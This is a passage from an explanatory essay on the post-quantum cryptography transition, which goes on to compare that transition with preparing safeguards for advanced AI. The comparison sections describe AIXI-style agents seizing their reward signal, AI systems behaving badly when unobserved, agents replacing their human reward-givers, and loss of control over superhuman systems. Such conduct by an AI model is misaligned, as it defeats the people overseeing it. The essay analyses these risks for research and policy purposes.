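Merkle tree certificates address the size problem. An authority hashes all the certificates, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. It signs that hash instead of each certificate. With eight certificates, A to H, a site can prove that C is in the tree by sending three hashes: one for D, one for A and B together, and one for E to H. The browser combines them with C's hash and checks that the result matches the signed hash. Each doubling of the tree adds one hash to the proof, so with a million certificates, each proof needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

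Browsers can download the signed tops of the trees in advance, so the site sends no authority signature. It needs no log receipts either, because the tree is already public. The site sends only its own key, its signature on the connection, and a proof of up to 800 bytes. With ML-DSA-44, these total about 4.5 kilobytes instead of almost 15. The median certificate chain is now 3.2 kilobytes, so Tech Times's claim that the result is smaller than today's setup messages is probably true only for sites that keep an elliptic-curve key. A browser that has not updated recently will need a larger certificate.

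The main companies have settled on this design. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) says Chrome has no immediate plan to accept conventional post-quantum certificates on the public web. Chrome's developers are testing the new kind with Cloudflare, using an ordinary certificate as a backup for each one. They plan to add the first public issuers in early 2027 and open a separate list of trusted authorities to others in the third quarter.

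Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates, chose the same design in June and received more than €1 million for it from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency (Let's Encrypt, 2026). Apple will also accept these certificates if they carry three cosignatures and are valid for no more than seven days, according to *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* (Ivezic, 2026). *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Cloudflare is setting up its own certificate authority and has applied to four of the programs that decide which authorities browsers and devices trust.

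On 3 December Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline for becoming fully post-quantum from 2029 to 2027 because AI had sped up research. It aims to be ready to issue certificates by the end of March. Even if it succeeds, attackers who can break the old certificate authorities' keys will be able to impersonate its customers' sites until browsers stop trusting those authorities or the sites opt in to stricter checks.

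### Why a few companies could move so many people

Google could add post-quantum encryption to Chrome, and Cloudflare, which serves nearly 20% of all websites, could enable it on its own servers without asking its customers to do anything. But the origin servers, which host the websites behind Cloudflare, have thousands of different owners, and each owner has to update a server or pay someone to do it.

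Even Cloudflare found its internal connections harder to upgrade than the public web. In 2023 it asked every engineering team to stop work and check what cryptography its products used. Most upgrades were simple, and routine updates had already handled many of them, but it took time to find that out. The company did not upgrade the link from its WARP app until September 2025. Cloudflare's *Using AI to chart a course for our post-quantum migration* (2026) describes an AI tool for finding cryptography in its code, which the company was still building a year later.

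Westerbaan thinks organizations need recovery plans more than inventories of their cryptography, and should start by working out what would stop if that cryptography suddenly failed. Cloudflare also advises them to fix each system as they find it instead of completing a list first. This suits an office that relies mostly on browsers and cloud services, where software updates will make many of the changes. A manufacturer with 20-year-old controllers in the field still needs the list, because nobody else will update them.

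## How far does the comparison with preparing for advanced AI hold?

The post-quantum transition is a good precedent for starting work on AI safeguards before anyone agrees on when advanced AI will arrive, but it is much less useful for deciding what those safeguards should be. Cryptographers knew what an attacker would try to do, and they could test a defense by attacking it. Many AI safety researchers most fear that developers will build systems more capable than people and be unable to control them. Researchers don't know what such a system would try to do, and they can't test safeguards against it in the same way.

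### Who has made the comparison

Few people seem to have compared the two in writing. Muehlhauser and Hibbard made part of the comparison in *Exploratory Engineering in AI* (2014). They noted that since the 1980s researchers had been working out algorithms and error correction for quantum computers that nobody could yet build. They proposed studying future AI in the same way, because the usual safety methods, testing and formal proof, applied only to particular systems that already existed.

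Their example was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every action in every universe that a computer could simulate, gives simpler universes more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could do the full calculation, but theorists can prove things about finite versions. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that some agents of this kind would take control of their reward signal, like the laboratory rats that kept pressing a lever wired to their brains' reward circuits and stopped eating. A year later Hibbard described conditions under which an agent would avoid this.

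So theorists had found a hazard and a possible remedy before the machine existed. But Shor's algorithm would run on any large enough quantum computer, whatever its hardware, while these results apply only to agents that fit the model. Muehlhauser and Hibbard acknowledged that some experts doubted AIXI would lead to human-level AI, and today's language models came from a different approach.

In February 2023, a participant writing as Doge Protocol (2023) suggested on NIST's post-quantum mailing list an action plan for AI that could break encryption, "much like PQC effort". In the same post, *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?*, the participant asked whether AI could have broken SIKE sooner. Most of the cryptographers who answered were doubtful. Bas Westerbaan of Cloudflare called ChatGPT's chess underwhelming and noted that no AI can find a faster solution to a problem that has none.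 Mike Ounsworth of Entrust expected AI to speed up the discovery of better factoring and lattice algorithms, but not to invalidate existing security proofs.

Doge Protocol revived the thread in February 2025 with two possible signs that the world needed "post-AI cryptography". Either an AI would design an algorithm that NIST standardizes, or an AI would break a standard or a final-round candidate. Daniel Apon replied that "learning algorithms will not appreciably solve Learning With Errors problems". He may still be right, because the models that succeeded in 2026 worked out new mathematics, as a human cryptographer would, rather than learning to decrypt from examples. By July 2026 one of these models had weakened HAWK, which comes close to the second sign.

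Neither source works through the comparison in detail, so most of the analysis that follows is original.

### What carries over

Experts disagree about when AI will become dangerous, as they do about when quantum computers will break current encryption, and preparing for either takes years. Some of the damage in both cases is also permanent. An adversary who has recorded encrypted traffic keeps it even if the sender later upgrades the encryption. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back. The parallel is imperfect because newer models soon overtake a stolen one, while a recorded secret can stay valuable for decades.

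As with encryption, preparing for advanced AI can make sense without a forecast if it is cheap enough. A $1 million safeguard against $100 million of harm is worth buying if the chance of that harm is above 1%, so people who put the chance at 10% and at 60% can agree to buy it. If the safeguard instead means delaying a product at a cost of $30 million, it is worthwhile only if the chance is above 30%, and the same people will disagree.

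Expected arrival dates also affect how fast to work. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that the sooner advanced AI is likely to arrive, the faster funders should spend on safety research. Because the date is uncertain, some people plan for an early one. A forum post, *Implication of AI timelines on planning and solutions*, sets out a plan that would finish in 2036, although its author sees only a 10% chance that advanced AI will arrive by then. Valsorda chose 2029 for the post-quantum transition for similar reasons.

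### Mosca's inequality for AI safeguards

Mosca's rule is that some data will be exposed if X + Y > Z. The table shows what happens to each quantity when the hazard is AI.

| Quantity | For encryption | For AI safeguards | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | years the data must stay secret | years a released model stays in circulation | irrelevant to harm that happens at once |
| Y | years to install known algorithms | years to invent, test and install a safeguard | nobody can put a limit on the time to invent one |
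| Z | years until a machine can break today's keys | years until AI can cause a particular harm | each harm has its own date |

Most AI harms resemble forged signatures, because the attacker needs the capability at the time of the attack. X, the time data must stay secret, then drops out, and the rule becomes Y > Z, where Y is the time needed to deploy the safeguard and Z is the time until the capability arrives. But Y has no clear meaning if the safeguard doesn't exist yet. Cryptographers faced some of the same uncertainty in 1994, but they already had code-based and hash-based schemes from the 1970s. Nobody has a comparable set of methods for controlling a system more capable than its developers.

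Y and Z also depend on each other. A commenter on the same forum post argues that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, is much harder while models are still small. Suppose the research takes six years and dangerous AI is ten years away. By the rule, there are four years to spare. But if researchers can do only two years of the work on today's models, and need models that appear in year 8 for the other four, they will finish in year 12, two years late. Post-quantum cryptography differs here, because nobody needed a quantum computer to design or install ML-KEM. AI models may also help with safety research and shorten Y, though researchers would then have to check the work of the systems they are trying to make safe.

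The rule works best for a narrow hazard with a known remedy. If a hospital needs four years to replace software it cannot patch, and in two years attackers will have AI tools that can find the software's flaws, the hospital will be exposed for two years.

### Shor's algorithm and vaguer threats

Cryptographers could tell from Shor's paper that RSA and everything based on discrete logarithms would fail, and roughly how many operations an attack would take. No paper does this for advanced AI. The possible harms range from automated hacking to systems that escape human control, and researchers disagree about how the worst would happen.

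The quantum threat was never fully specified either. Shor's algorithm showed cryptographers which schemes to abandon, but the replacements had to resist every quantum algorithm, including those nobody had found yet, such as the one Anthropic published in November. And some AI threats are quite specific. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says the recent discoveries illustrate that AI will gain capabilities people did not expect. But Doge Protocol had described this capability in 2023, although specialists thought it unlikely.

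Another advantage for cryptographers was that they could define exactly what counts as a successful attack, such as recovering a private key or telling an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1. They could then design systems to prevent it without knowing what method an attacker would use. Nobody has an equally precise definition of failure for an AI system that handles open-ended tasks.

### Testing a defense

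Researchers could attack NIST's candidate algorithms and rank the ones that survived. When Beullens recovered a Rainbow key, anyone could check that the key worked. Alignment has no agreed test of this kind. An AI system that behaves well on a thousand test questions may behave badly in a situation the testers did not think of, or when it can detect that nobody is checking.

Cryptographers cannot test for security directly either, so they rely on long public scrutiny, as Goldwasser argues they should. AI developers could do the same by publishing their safeguards, paying outsiders to try to defeat them, and reporting every failure.

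This would produce useful evidence about particular safeguards, but the evidence would go out of date quickly. RSA has stayed the same while people attacked it for almost fifty years. Developers often replace an AI model within months, and nobody knows how much of the old model's record applies to the new one.

### A machine without aims

A quantum computer has no aims and does not adapt to a defense, but an AI system trained to reach a goal may find a way around whatever blocks it. Muehlhauser and Hibbard cite Daniel Dewey's argument that an AIXI-like agent that depended on people for its rewards would try to replace them with something more reliable.

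The people who use quantum computers will have aims, and cryptographers have always designed against intelligent opponents who know the system and look for its weakest point. That experience is directly useful against people who misuse AI, but less so when the opponent could be the AI system itself. ML-KEM works whether or not the attacker cooperates, while many AI safeguards consist of training the model to behave well and fail if that training doesn't work.

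### Slowing the builders or relying on them

Protecting encryption did not require stopping Google or IBM from building quantum computers, though some researchers have proposed restricting how the machines are used. *Quantum for Good and the Societal Impact of Quantum Computing* (2024) suggests that companies screen the programs customers run, or sell access only for chemistry, so that nobody can use the hardware to break codes. It treats these restrictions as a supplement to migration. New cryptography protects against every machine, including one owned by a government that could ignore the restrictions.

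Many AI hazards allow the same kind of defense. A bank can fix its software before AI-equipped attackers find the flaws, without anyone slowing AI development. But this defense does not work for loss of control, because there is no single target to protect. The main proposals for addressing that danger include delaying advanced AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delay gives researchers more time to work on alignment but prolongs other dangers, such as engineered diseases, that superintelligent AI might reduce. Whether delay lowers the total risk therefore depends largely on how dangerous AI is compared with those other dangers.

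In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his models, which consider only people who already exist, developing it is often worthwhile even at a high chance of catastrophe. For many parameter settings, the best strategy is to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly. Counting future generations could change that answer, because they would lose everything in a catastrophe and gain little from getting superintelligence sooner. The post-quantum transition never required weighing a risk of catastrophe against deaths from delay.

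AI developers also build most of the safeguards for their own systems, and a safeguard that delays a product costs them money. Cryptography had conflicts of interest too. Google builds quantum computers and also decides which encryption Chrome uses, and the NSA breaks codes while advising people how to protect them. Publishing the algorithms reduced the problem because anyone could then look for flaws in them. Outsiders need the developer's permission to test an unreleased AI model. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release partly to give defenders time to act. That is a good reason for testing, but the public must trust the companies to report what they find.

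### What researchers can study now

AI researchers have a clear advantage over cryptographers because they can experiment on current models, measure how often a safeguard fails, and try to improve it. Nobody can yet run Shor's algorithm against a real key. But in 2014, Muehlhauser and Hibbard had to reason mostly about idealized agents.

The value of these experiments depends on whether the results will hold for more capable models. Cryptographers face a similar question when they break deliberately small keys, as Straznickas and Weis did with HAWK-256, but they have formulas for estimating how much harder full-sized keys are to break. AI researchers have no equally reliable way to predict how well a safeguard will work as models improve.

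### Which forecasts were worse?

Few quantum forecasts can be checked yet. Mosca gave a one-in-seven chance for 2026, which is nearly over without a public machine, and most other forecasts run to 2029 or later. Many more AI forecasts can be checked, and recent ones have mostly underestimated progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

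| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
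| Solving a major open mathematics problem (median AI researcher) | about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last forecast came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers and was 28 years too late. Todd had given only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. But forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic output by now, and Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies for the end of 2026 may prove too high.

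These misses are not independent, because AI progress sped up after 2024. Todd explains that he was unsure whether the faster pace would last, so his early forecasts fell between the old trend and the new one. Other forecasting records look better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, against a result of 40.7%. The biggest miss was on Cybench, a hacking test, where forecasters expected 62% and the best result was 82%. The State of AI Report, an annual review, graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

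Forecasters badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and hacking, two of the skills most useful for breaking encryption, though they do not always underestimate its progress. The experts surveyed in 2025 about the threat to encryption estimated the odds that a quantum computer would break it, so their figures left out the chance that AI would find a mathematical weakness first.

### Robustness or luck?

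In 2026, AI gave the defenses prepared against quantum computers a new purpose and made them urgent. Axios, for example, published an article titled *How "post-quantum security" could protect us from an AI nightmare* (Scribner, 2026).

At least one group, the security company Trail of Bits, argued for replacing the old cryptography whether or not a quantum computer ever arrived. Its *Quantum is unimportant to post-quantum* (2024) pointed out that RSA, Diffie-Hellman and elliptic curves all depend on versions of one mathematical problem, the hidden subgroup problem. A fast way to solve it, even on an ordinary computer, would break nearly all the public-key cryptography on the internet. As historical evidence, the company cited the steady growth in the size of RSA keys. In the early 1990s the encryption program PGP called a 992-bit key "military grade", and by 2024 experts suspected that intelligence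 agencies could break one.

Its conclusion holds up well. Designers had to use different mathematics to escape Shor's algorithm, and this also protects against many other attacks on factoring and discrete logarithms. Anthropic and OpenAI say this is why the weaknesses they found do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. But Trail of Bits had noted that elliptic curves, unlike RSA, had not needed ever-larger keys. If Valsorda is right about 256-bit curves, elliptic curves ran into trouble even though their historical record was the most reassuring.

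The timing was lucky, because if AI models had found the same weaknesses in 2020, NIST would have had no finished standard for general use to recommend. After Claude's attack on HAWK in July, the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that there could not be a better time for AI to get good at breaking cryptography, because the world was already replacing it (quoted in Willison, 2026). He made an exception in case AI undermines all the hard problems that cryptography relies on, or we live in "Minicrypt", a hypothetical world where ciphers and hash-based signatures such as SLH-DSA are secure but public-key encryption is impossible, so ML-KEM would be insecure.

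It was also lucky that the practical weaknesses were in the old mathematics. The same year, AI models found a quantum algorithm for structured lattices. It was too slow to matter, but nothing in NIST's selection process guaranteed that. If the models had found a practical attack on ML-KEM for ordinary computers, people who used ML-KEM without a hybrid would have been worse off for migrating early.

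Hybrids, backup standards and software that its owners can update quickly would have helped in either case. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, writes that cryptography is "designed around the possibility of its own obsolescence". According to Mowshowitz's timeline, Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December, a day after the NSA's advisory, that they would move away from P-256. An AI developer can prepare in a similar way by making sure it can quickly replace a faulty model with an older one, as long as it still controls every copy of the faulty model.
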